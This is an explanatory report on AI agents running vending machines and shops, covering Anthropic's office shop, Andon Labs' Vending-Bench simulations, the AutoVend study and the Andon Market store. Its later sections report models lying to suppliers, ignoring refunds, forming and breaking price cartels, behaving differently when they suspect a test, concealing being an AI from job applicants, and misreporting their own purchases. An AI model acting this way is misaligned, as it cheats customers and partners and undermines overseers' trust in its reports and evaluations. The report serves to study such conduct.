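In August, Andon Labs reported that its seven machines, at several companies and running on six AI models, had made just over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs regularly intervened to help them.

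That is an average of about $2,000 in sales per machine. If everything had sold at a 50% margin, each machine would have made a gross profit of $1,000, enough to pay for about 33 hours of labour at a hypothetical $30 an hour. Revenue was small even on good days. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on making $408.75 in sales in a day, about twice the target.

According to The Decoder, the chart shows a profit every week from October. The Decoder calls the shop profitable, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote that the business had started to make money, but also joked that a cynic might object to foreign expansion by a shop that "cannot yet reliably make a profit on even the most in-demand items".

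The two statements are compatible, because profits on some products can cover losses on others. For example, if the shop made $4 on each of 50 stress balls and lost $5 on each of 10 hats, it would still be $150 ahead. But Anthropic gives no total for the year, so it is unclear whether the profits in autumn made up for the losses in spring. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring", but gives no figures either.

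The weekly chart probably leaves out the newsroom trial. In the second half of November, the Wall Street Journal's shop was more than $1,000 in the red after about a week, but The Decoder saw no weekly loss on the chart after September. Anthropic also lists only San Francisco, New York and London as locations. The reported profits therefore seem to come entirely from shops serving Anthropic staff, many of whom had lost interest in tricking Claudius by then.

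### What a newer model did without the later changes

Several of the agents in Andon Labs' August report ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025. They offered a Cybertruck for $1, drafted the email to MIT about buying algorithms, and described a delay in paying refunds as an apocalypse. The newer model was not enough to prevent very bad decisions, even at a site where the agents already had a chief executive.

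The report doesn't show whether Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes than Sonnet 3.7, because it gives no separate sales or profits for each model. Its total also includes agents on weaker models, such as the small OpenAI model that made up a pricing team.

These agents didn't show the effect of a newer model alone either, since Andon Labs had started improving the tools by June. It also sent its agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. In June Anthropic had suggested something similar, "structured reflection on its business success". Andon Labs used the daily message mainly to see what the agents were thinking, and it evidently didn't make them profitable. Reminders from people about the profit goal seem to have helped more.

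The next model, Sonnet 4.5, may have helped more. Anthropic released it at the end of September, just before the unbroken run of profitable weeks began. But Anthropic hasn't said when Claudius switched to it, and other improvements during phase two could also explain the profits.

### The changes and Anthropic's verdict on each

Anthropic made at least ten kinds of change in phase two:

| Change | Anthropic's verdict |
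|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | A major change, but no separate result |
| Customer records | No separate result |
| Inventory that shows what each item cost | Meant to reduce sales at a loss; no separate result |
| Web browser and deeper product research | "Helped a lot" |
| Reminders, payment links and feedback forms | "Quality of life" tools; no separate result |
| Required checks of price and delivery time | Among the most effective changes |
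| Better prompts | Helped to reduce unwise discounts and stop the all-night chats |
| Seymour Cash, the chief executive | Not much help, and possibly a hindrance |
| Clothius, the merchandise agent | More successful than Cash, partly because its role was separate |
| A second San Francisco machine and shops in New York and London | A response to demand; no verdict on profit |

The list leaves out some other help. Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches and bought the laser etching machine. Anthropic also thanks two people for sales advice, but doesn't say what the advice was or whether Claudius received it directly.

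These verdicts come from people who watched the shop closely, but Anthropic published before-and-after counts only for Cash, such as the 80% fall in discounts. The Decoder concluded that structure did more for profits than raw intelligence. Anthropic's report doesn't draw that conclusion, because it never compares the effects of the new models and the new tools.

The extra locations could have increased total profit without making Claudius any better at running a shop. If one machine earns $50 a week, four similar machines earn $200. More locations could also have multiplied its losses, so it made sense to fix the pricing first. Staff in New York and London may also have been easier customers because they had had less time to learn which tricks worked.

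### Why procedures helped more than a chief executive

The price and delivery check was an instruction in a prompt, so Claudius could presumably have skipped it, although Anthropic wrote of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures. The check still seems to have worked better than the instructions against discounts that Andon Labs' agents commonly ignored.

One likely reason is that customers had little cause to object to it. Looking up a supplier's price only makes the customer wait, while obeying a ban on discounts means refusing what the customer wants. The check also gives the agent a fact from outside the conversation before it commits to a price. Once Claudius knows that a cube costs $48, it is much less likely to offer one for $35.

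Anthropic compared procedures to an institution's memory because they help employees avoid common mistakes. Procedures are particularly useful for an agent that forgets. Claudius doesn't need to remember losing money on tungsten cubes if its instructions require it to check the cost every time.

Cash had the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model, and it relied on Claudius for much of what it knew about customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose Claudius wrongly wants to grant 20 requests. A reviewer that misses a fifth of bad requests, regardless of Claudius's opinion, would approve 4 of them, while one that agrees with Claudius on nine in ten would approve 18. Cash approved most of the requests it received, though some of them were presumably reasonable.

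Andon Labs wrote in August that two operations agents had worked under a chief executive for months without trying to overrule or sidestep it, so disobedience doesn't seem to have been the problem. Many of the chief executive's decisions that they accepted were bad.

A chief executive built on another company's model might not have been much stricter. Andon Labs described all its agents, which ran on models from more than one developer, as very sycophantic (too eager to please). Software that rejected any price below cost would be more reliable, because customers couldn't talk it into a discount. But it would also block sensible exceptions, such as selling food below cost just before it expires, unless a person could approve them.

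### What caused the original mistakes

Anthropic and Andon Labs have suggested four main causes: training to be helpful, missing tools, weak memory and poor judgement of what is reasonable.

The later results fairly strongly support the idea that training to be helpful made Claudius too generous. Cash was lenient despite instructions to put profit first, and the eagerness to please appeared in every model Andon Labs used. However, the fall in discounts suggests that prompts can partly counteract this training.

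In June, Anthropic suggested a more direct remedy, training a model specifically for business by rewarding sound decisions, but it didn't try this in phase two. Comparing such a model with an ordinary Claude model that had the same tools would show much more clearly how far the general training was to blame.

**Missing tools** explain many of the pricing mistakes. The founders told Latent Space that they built the first version of the shop in about three days, using almost the same code as their simulation, and that it wasn't designed for special orders. Quotes became more realistic once Claudius had better research tools and instructions to use them.

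But Claudius could already search the web in phase one, so it could probably have looked up the price of a tungsten cube. The main problem with the cubes may have been that it hadn't been told to search.

The role of **weak memory** is harder to judge. Forgetting could explain some mistakes, such as the return of the discount codes, but Anthropic doesn't report how much the later customer records, reminders and shared memory helped. Better memory wouldn't have prevented the onion contract, because Cash had all the terms when it called the idea brilliant.

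The changes did least to fix one cause of the mistakes, **poor judgement of what is reasonable**. Even with newer models and better tools, the agents offered a security guard less than the minimum wage and accepted a false report of how a whole department had voted. Anthropic called this a concerning level of naivety. The new tools helped Claudius find facts, such as a supplier's price, but didn't help it judge when to doubt a customer or a plan.

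These explanations overlap. An agent that tries to please customers has less reason to question what they say, and one that has lost track of the shop's balance is more likely to treat a foolish purchase as reasonable. Since Andon Labs' agents did better after a reminder, a fixed list of questions might also help, such as how much the shop could lose and who gave the customer authority.

### Why phase one and phase two are hard to compare

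The shop got newer models, tools and prompts in overlapping steps, so the weekly chart can't show which of them raised profits. Anthropic wrote only that the changes "seem to have" stabilised the business and eventually improved it.

The customers' behavior also changed. Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped the shop even if Claudius had stayed the same. They also bought different products, including branded goods that were easier to sell at a profit.

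Phase one was also short, and the tungsten cubes had a very large effect on its result. Another month with the same model and tools might have gone much better without the cubes, or worse if people had thought to ask for gold bars earlier.

The later results would have looked worse if the agents had run the shop without human help. Staff stopped the onion contract and the illegal wage offer, and the project's overseers removed the human chief executive. The onion contract alone could have cost the shop more than it lost in all of phase one.

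Andon Labs also intervened regularly at its machines, and Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed "a great deal of human support". Some of this support was physical work, which any software agent would need people to do. The rest was getting the agents out of awkward situations with customers, which an owner would have to pay someone to do. Neither company has published how many hours the support took, or whether the agents needed less of it by December.

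### A test that could separate the causes

Anthropic could separate the effect of the models from that of the tools by running all four combinations of old and new. These weekly profits are invented:

| | Phase-one tools | Phase-two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | –$50 | +$10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | –$20 | +$90 |

The last version improves on the first by $140. The new model alone adds $30, the new tools alone add $60, and the remaining $50 appears only when the shop has both, perhaps because the newer model uses the tools better. Comparing only the first and last versions would not reveal this breakdown, because the same $140 could have come almost entirely from the model or almost entirely from the tools.

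The "new tools" in this test would include the required procedures but not Cash. Anthropic could then run the best version with and without a chief executive, and with a chief executive built on a different model. It could test the procedures separately by giving Claudius the research tools with and without the instruction to use them before every quote.

To account for customers getting bored, four offices could run each of the four versions for a month, with the order varying between offices. Each version would then face both new and experienced customers. The shops would need the same starting balance, range of goods and hourly labour charge. Staff in every office could also try the same things, including offering $100 for a $15 drink, using a made-up discount code and presenting forged board minutes.

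People would still have to stop anything illegal or dangerous. They could record each intervention, how long it took and how much the shop would probably have lost without it. Anthropic could then report the profit with and without these interventions, after deducting labour, missing stock and model costs. Several rounds would be better than one, since a craze for one product, such as metal cubes, could decide the result of a single round.

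Anthropic could have run such a test in 2025. It had shops in three offices and was still able to run the phase-one version for the newsroom in November. But the test would have been slow, and Anthropic would have had to leave known faults in some shops for months.

Andon Labs' simulation is a cheaper way to test part of this. The founders told Latent Space that they give every model the same simple set of tools, so that the scores reflect the model more than the software around it. They acknowledged that even a simple set might happen to suit one model better than another. But researchers can use the simulation to compare old and new Claude models without a new chief executive, a laser etching machine or tired customers affecting the result.

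## Newer Claude models in simulated vending businesses

Newer Claude models have made far more money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business than the ones Claudius used in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran the office shops late that year, ended a simulated year with $3,839, and Claude Opus 5 ended one with $11,182 in July 2026. Opus 5 also made different mistakes. Claudius gave its customers too much, while Opus 5 ignored refund requests, invented quotes from rival suppliers and broke agreements with its competitors.

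### How Vending-Bench 2 works

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of its simulation, Andon Labs added problems it had met with its real machines, according to the simulation's web page. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, and moves the delivered goods from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location fee is $2 a day, so a model that never sold anything would run out of money in about eight months. A run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than 10 days in a row.

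Some suppliers try to cheat the model with unreasonable prices or bait-and-switch offers, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand a refund at any time.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, normally averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count, and the model is told that only its balance matters. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

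In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and start price wars, but each is scored separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a model can earn more by joining a price agreement, and still more by secretly breaking it. Suppose two shops buy cola for $1 a can and 100 customers a week choose between them. If both charge $2.50, each sells 50 cans and makes $75. A shop that secretly drops its price to $2.40 could sell all 100 and make $140, until the other responds.

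### Scores from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2

Sonnet, Opus and Fable are separate lines of Claude models, and a higher version number hasn't always meant a higher score:

| Claude model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 |
| Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |

The largest increase in earnings among the Opus models came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It made about 60% more than Opus 4.5 and, as Futurism reported, well over the roughly $5,500 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro made. Opus 5 set a record in July, but it beat Opus 4.7 by only $245. Andon Labs gives a range of ±$2,094 around the average for Opus 5, so it may not have been better than Opus 4.7 at running the business.

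Models from other companies have since overtaken Claude. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a video report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the standings as of mid-November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, and Fable 5.2 was twelfth. Even the leader made about a quarter of what a strong human strategy was estimated to make.

These balances don't include the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts at $476 a year for Opus 5.5, $104 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. With that cost and the starting $500 deducted, Opus 5.5 made about $8,260 and Astra made about $14,200, less than $400 ahead of Sol.

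### Opus 5 against its competitors

Opus 5 made more money than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a machine alone, but Sol won when they competed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports Andon Labs' findings from six competitive games. Across the six games, Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54, while Sol paid $655. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty.

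Ignoring those emails probably added little to its profits. Sol paid about $109 a game in refunds, roughly 1% of what Opus 5 made in a year on its own, and still won. A real shop would also lose customers by ignoring their emails.

Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. Andon Labs says it proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and deals in which each shop would sell different products. In a real market, making these agreements would be more serious than breaking them, because customers benefit when a cartel ends.

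The models could report problems to simulated management, but every email got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. Opus 5 therefore had much less supervision than Claudius, whose purchases needed human approval for most of 2025.

Some press accounts confuse the single-player and competitive versions of the test. The $11,182 record comes from the single-player leaderboard, but TechRepublic describes it as the result of a year of competition. Vending Times (2026) likewise reports that Opus 5 finished the competitive test with the highest average balance. TechRepublic also reports that Sol won the competition, which contradicts its description of the record.

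### Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Two Claude models from shortly before Opus 5 show that conduct and profit don't always move together. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and no longer did the other things.

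Opus 4.8 also made much less money than recent Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". Opus 4.7 could talk suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the competitive games, it kept the price of a Coke well above its rivals' even after sales had stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". Claudius had been similarly stubborn about the $3.00 price of its Coke Zero, and had believed its customers as readily as Opus 4.8 believed its suppliers.

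Opus 4.8 may have done poorly partly because it reasoned too much. When Andon Labs ran it again at a lower reasoning setting, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window more than twice as often. Each time, the software replaced the full history with a summary, and Andon Labs suspects that the model lost useful information this way. This is better evidence that memory problems cause business mistakes than anything from the office, because only the reasoning setting changed between the two runs. But the extra reasoning might have harmed the model's decisions in some other way.

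The improvement in Opus 4.8's conduct may also be less reassuring than it looks, because the model seemed to turn down shady deals mostly to avoid the consequences. In one case it rejected collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Sonnet 4.5 had turned down collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Fable 5, released in June, behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and didn't gain from it. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it made less money than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting and lost to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the competitive games. It was the only one of those three to start price collusion. It also lied to a supplier about a lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

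In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten by chance, so those runs alone aren't enough to establish that Fable 5 is more collusive. Fable 5 also sent its competitors about six times as many emails, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordinating prices.

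Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect the behaviour than on how much harm it would do.

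### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Opus 5.5, which Andon Labs tested in September 2026, never colluded, unlike some earlier models. It considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it still refused customers their refunds and lied to suppliers.

Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This test excludes most honest mistakes, which are hard to rule out for Claudius's false statements in the office. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly these lower prices "for months". It had used that distributor for only about three weeks. It listed a can of Coca-Cola at $0.95 that had cost it about $1.20.

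In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a different supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price.

GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. It won three of four competitive games against Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, averaging $10,530 to Opus 5.5's $8,094. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, yet it made more money than any Claude model.

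Fable 5.2 had a different problem in November. It knew it was in a test. 新智元 reports, citing a post by Andon Labs, that the model remembered reading the paper about the benchmark and recalled that each product had a price elasticity (how strongly demand reacts to price), a reference price and base sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It was partly right, because Andon Labs had built dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands into the simulation.

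This suspicion seems to have made Fable 5.2 timid. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things. Andon Labs thinks this timidity only partly explains its low score. Still, it made about $4,200 more than Fable 5.1.

### Why the mistakes changed direction

The change from generosity to stinginess could come from the models or from the test, since the same model might well be generous in the office and stingy in the simulation. Office customers could keep arguing with Claudius and could see how it treated everyone else. In the simulation, a model that ignores a refund email keeps the money, and it works under instructions that only the money counts.

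That can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 has worked in both settings. It gave away all its stock in the newsroom, but in simulated businesses it talked about keeping to its "honest strategy" and refused to collude. The later Claude models that formed cartels had much the same incentives, so the models themselves must have become more willing to collude. The evidence for a change is weaker for refunds, because Andon Labs has not published refund totals for Sonnet 4.5 alongside those for Opus 5.

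Andon Labs thinks models misbehave when their training rewards them for it, and then look for ways to avoid seeing themselves as bad. If so, the business training Anthropic once suggested as a remedy could replace Claudius's weakness with a worse one, unless that training rewarded honest dealing as well as profit.

### AutoVend and the simple stock rule

Vending-Bench 2 compares models mainly with one another. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared them with an ordinary stock-control program, and four of five models did worse than the program.

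In the simulation, one agent runs 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, offices and shopping areas for 180 days. It starts with 40,000 yuan, chooses from 1,372 products and keeps its stock in a shared warehouse. Orders normally take three days to arrive. Sending someone to restock a machine costs 35 yuan a day, however much they put in it, so if each item makes a profit of 3 yuan, the visit has to lead to at least 12 sales to cover the cost. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and the agent pays a 1,000-yuan fine for each expired item it sells. The score is the agent's cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock.

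Shi and colleagues based simulated demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. Their simulated sales came within 0.7% of the real total in a later test period, although predictions for individual machines in a given week were much less accurate. They chose the effect of price on demand themselves, without checking it against real sales.

The program estimates demand for each product from the last 30 days and restocks once a week. It decides how much to stock by comparing the profit lost on each missed sale, *u*, with the cost of each leftover item, *o*. The standard rule is to stock enough to meet demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). If a missed sale costs 3 yuan and a leftover item costs 1 yuan, the probability is 3/4, so the shop should have enough in about three weeks out of four. The program also chooses products by their past sales and tries small price changes to see which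 increase profit.

Each model ran the network three times at its highest reasoning setting:

| Agent | Final assets (yuan) | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 89% |
| Stock-control program | 210,970 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 42% |

All 15 runs made a profit, but only the three by GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program.

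Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other agent, at 0.16%, but only because it stocked very little. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days, even though it had suitable products in the warehouse, and its selection of products was the weakest. Its prices, however, were the closest to the most profitable ones for the goods on its shelves. This was a large improvement on Claudius, which guessed at the price of tungsten cubes, but Sonnet 5.5 could look up what every product cost, and a bad price loses less profit when the machines are half empty.

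Empty shelves hurt sales especially badly because fuller machines attract more customers in this simulation. A product in a machine that is a third full has about 58% of the appeal it would have in a full one. Shi and colleagues chose the strength of this effect, so Sonnet 5.5 might have come closer to matching the program under different assumptions.

The other agents had trouble planning deliveries and learning from mistakes. Kimi K3 once tried to move goods to seven sites without checking whether the warehouse had the right products, and the software rejected all 49 instructions. It also kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, even though one of them wasn't selling and it already had 2,158 units of that product. DeepSeek's agent paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had made about 5 yuan since the last visit, and added only four items. GLM's agent corrected four impossible instructions,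 then issued the original versions again five days later, much as Claudius brought back discount codes soon after abolishing them.

Shi and colleagues also compared an early month with a late one and found that daily growth had slowed in 13 of the 15 runs. The weather, holidays and the agents' stock had also changed, so this doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. But a fixed rule has an obvious advantage because it applies the same calculation every week, while an agent must remember to do it. This fits Anthropic's experience with required procedures in the office.

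### What simulations leave out

A simulation can test whether a newer model buys well, keeps its machine stocked and sets sensible prices under the same conditions as an older one. This evidence suggests that the better Claude models can do all three for a simulated year, but that some new releases cannot.

A simulation is a poor test of the mistakes that customers talked Claudius into. Simulated customers can complain, but they don't invent discounts, copy an employee's Slack profile or forge the minutes of a board meeting. AutoVend's customers can only buy something or leave. A model could rank first in either simulation and still give a tungsten cube to someone who claimed to be an influencer.

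If a model suspects it is being tested, its behavior doesn't reliably predict what it would do in a real shop either. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It might treat real customers better, or it might find another excuse not to pay.

Models can also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

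Models' awareness of being tested is probably a growing problem. Anthropic found that it had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% with Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The author criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on how this changed the model's behaviour. In a vending simulation, this awareness could make a model look either more ruthless or more honest than it would be with real customers.

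Simulated customers also turn up without any marketing. In late 2026, Andon Labs gave Fable 5.2 and two rival models real money to start 15 businesses, and all 15 lost money in the first 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

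## Newer agents in real shops in 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and neither business had made a profit as of the latest reports. Published accounts don't show either agent selling goods below cost or giving discounts to everyone who asked, as Claudius did. But both agents bought things they didn't need, and the shop's agent forgot a rule it had written. Another Andon Labs agent, which bought supplies for a conference, refused a forged letter but recorded purchases it hadn't made.

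### The office shop since December 2025

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published another report on its office shop since December 2025. The main public claims about the shop come from Lukas Petersson, who co-founded and runs Andon Labs. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson told a Fortune conference in June 2026 that the machine had become "a bit boring" after six months because it was doing so well. After a year, he said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

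The first claim fits Anthropic's chart, which shows a profit every week from October 2025, about six months after the shop opened. The shop may also have become boring because staff had stopped trying to trick it. The comparison with humans goes well beyond the published evidence. To test it, a person would have to run a similar machine with the same budget and customers, and neither company has reported such a test. In Andon Labs' simulation, the best model made about a quarter of what the company thinks a strong human strategy would earn, though an office fridge may be much easier to run than the simulated business.

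Petersson has a commercial reason to present AI agents as capable, and at the same conference he urged large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of their business. He also said that a vending business was zero years away from running without people, a company like Walmart two years away, and health care five. Anthropic had written only six months earlier that its agents needed a great deal of human support. In Petersson's favour, many of the most embarrassing stories about Andon Labs' agents come from Andon Labs itself.

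### Andon Market

Andon Labs said in its launch announcement that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, as quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an affluent part of San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit.

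Andon Market opened in April 2026. The agent Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, designed the brand, commissioned a mural and hired two people to work in the shop. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and phone.

Luna seems to have had much more freedom to spend than Claudius. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's 13th day, Luna wrote that it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreed deals with artists without anyone approving them first. It went to its "Board", a group of people at Andon Labs, when a checkout tool broke. Luna was replying to sceptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs showing which decisions people had made, but it gave examples instead. Since agents like this often make false claims about their own work, the post is weak evidence that Luna had little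 help.

### High prices and a failed attempt to bargain

Andon Market had no price tags because the founders wanted customers to talk to Luna, according to the Shop! Association, a retail trade group that summarised a New York Times article about the shop. Customers had to pick up a telephone attached to an iPad to find out what something cost. Luna charged $28 for a mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap, which the article called steep even for San Francisco.

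These prices are very unlikely to be below cost, so Luna doesn't seem to have repeated Claudius's mistake with the tungsten cubes. It also had access to data on what its goods cost. The more relevant comparison is Claudius's $3.00 Coke Zero, which customers could get free from the next fridge. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* says that most of Luna's products were probably on Amazon, apart from the shop's own-brand goods.

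High prices can still make sense for a boutique. If a mug costs the shop $8, it makes $20 by selling the mug for $28 but only $8 by selling it for $16, so it would have to sell two and a half times as many at $16 to make the same profit. Andon Labs hasn't published sales by product, so it's unclear whether Luna's prices were too high. Hiding the prices may also have put off some customers, but the founders made that decision.

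Luna was also firmer than Claudius with at least one customer. Elliot Lee told Axios that he had tried to "gaslight" Luna. He haggled over prices, including that of a $75 hoodie, and asked how Luna had set them. Luna refused to reveal its margins and gave him no discount.

One visit is a much easier test than Claudius faced. Claudius tended to resist short attempts at persuasion and give in to long ones, and a customer standing at a shop telephone is less likely to keep trying for hours than an employee or a journalist typing in Slack. There are no published counts of Luna's discounts or refunds. iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF* describes getting a free sticker and hearing that the shop gave away coffee in the morning, but ordinary shops do that too.

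### Too many candles

Luna was worse at deciding what to buy and how much. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna's choice of the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large orders that the shop didn't need. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna listed tea, chocolate, stationery, art prints, vinyl records and tungsten cubes among its stock.

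Claudius had buyers for its tungsten cubes, but Luna had to stock a new shop before it had any customers, which is harder. A shopkeeper with no sales records should probably start with small orders of many things. Luna's choice of books on AI makes some sense, since it wrote that some people came because an AI ran the shop, and those people might well buy a book about AI.

The deals with artists were a better way to get stock. Luna arranged to sell some work on consignment, which normally means the shop pays the artist only after a piece sells. An unsold print takes up space but costs the shop nothing. One artist told Axios that she had filled out forms and negotiated directly with Luna over which pieces to display and on what terms.

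### Staff schedules and a forgotten policy

Claudius had no employees, although it once tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Luna posted job listings, interviewed people by phone and hired two of them, but then failed to schedule anyone for opening day (SFist, 2026). The shop had other staff scheduling problems in its first two weeks.

Luna didn't tell some job candidates that it was an AI, because it thought they would be less likely to take the job if they knew, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch announcement. Claudius had once claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, but it seemed confused and gained nothing from the claim. Luna kept silent to help it hire people, which makes its silence more like the lies that newer Claude models have told suppliers in simulations.

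In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It warned the worker and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

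Some accounts of the dismissal leave out the human role. The summary of KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from December 2026, says that Luna made the decision. That is only partly true, since Luna might never have considered dismissal if nobody had raised it. The human involvement also conflicts with Petersson's claim, two months before the dismissal, that Andon Labs' businesses ran without human decision-makers. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement.

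Two of Claudius's faults may have combined here. Luna didn't stick to its own decision, just as Claudius didn't stick to its plan to end discount codes. Luna had the policy in its memory but didn't look for it until someone told it to. It was also lenient, as Claudius was with customers who wanted a discount. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. But Luna may have been patient on principle, because in its second week it had written that it would work with a struggling employee before considering dismissal.

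### Sales and losses

Luna predicted in April that the shop could make a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU this was unlikely, and they were right. Stan reported in mid-August that the shop had made sales but no profit, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* still described it as loss-making in September, though its staff were content. Andon Labs' agents had been similarly optimistic about gym passes in 2025.

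Precise figures are scarce, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending in the opening month at about $13,000, and early revenue was only about $2,000. Backlund said at the time that Luna could do each of the basic tasks, such as buying stock and setting reasonable prices, but perhaps lacked "something more strategic".

A photograph that KQED published on 2 December shows the shop's iPad with the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, and a more recent figure, $26,247.21. KQED describes the picture without explaining what the figure measures. If it is the bank balance, Luna has about a quarter of its original $100,000 left. If it is total revenue since April, it would pay two full-time employees for about 13 weeks at a hypothetical $25 an hour, with nothing left for rent or stock. If it is one month's sales, the shop is doing much better. Luna still ran on Sonnet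 4.6 in mid-August, so the lack of profit reported then isn't evidence of how the shop has done under the newer model.

Reports also conflict on which costs Luna has to cover. Luna told Sherwood News that its margins had to cover the rent. Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's staff, told Axios that Anthropic and Andon Labs would pay for rent and operations for three years and that there was no pressure to make a profit. Axios's account of who pays may also be unreliable, because Axios calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic, while other reports describe it as an independent startup.

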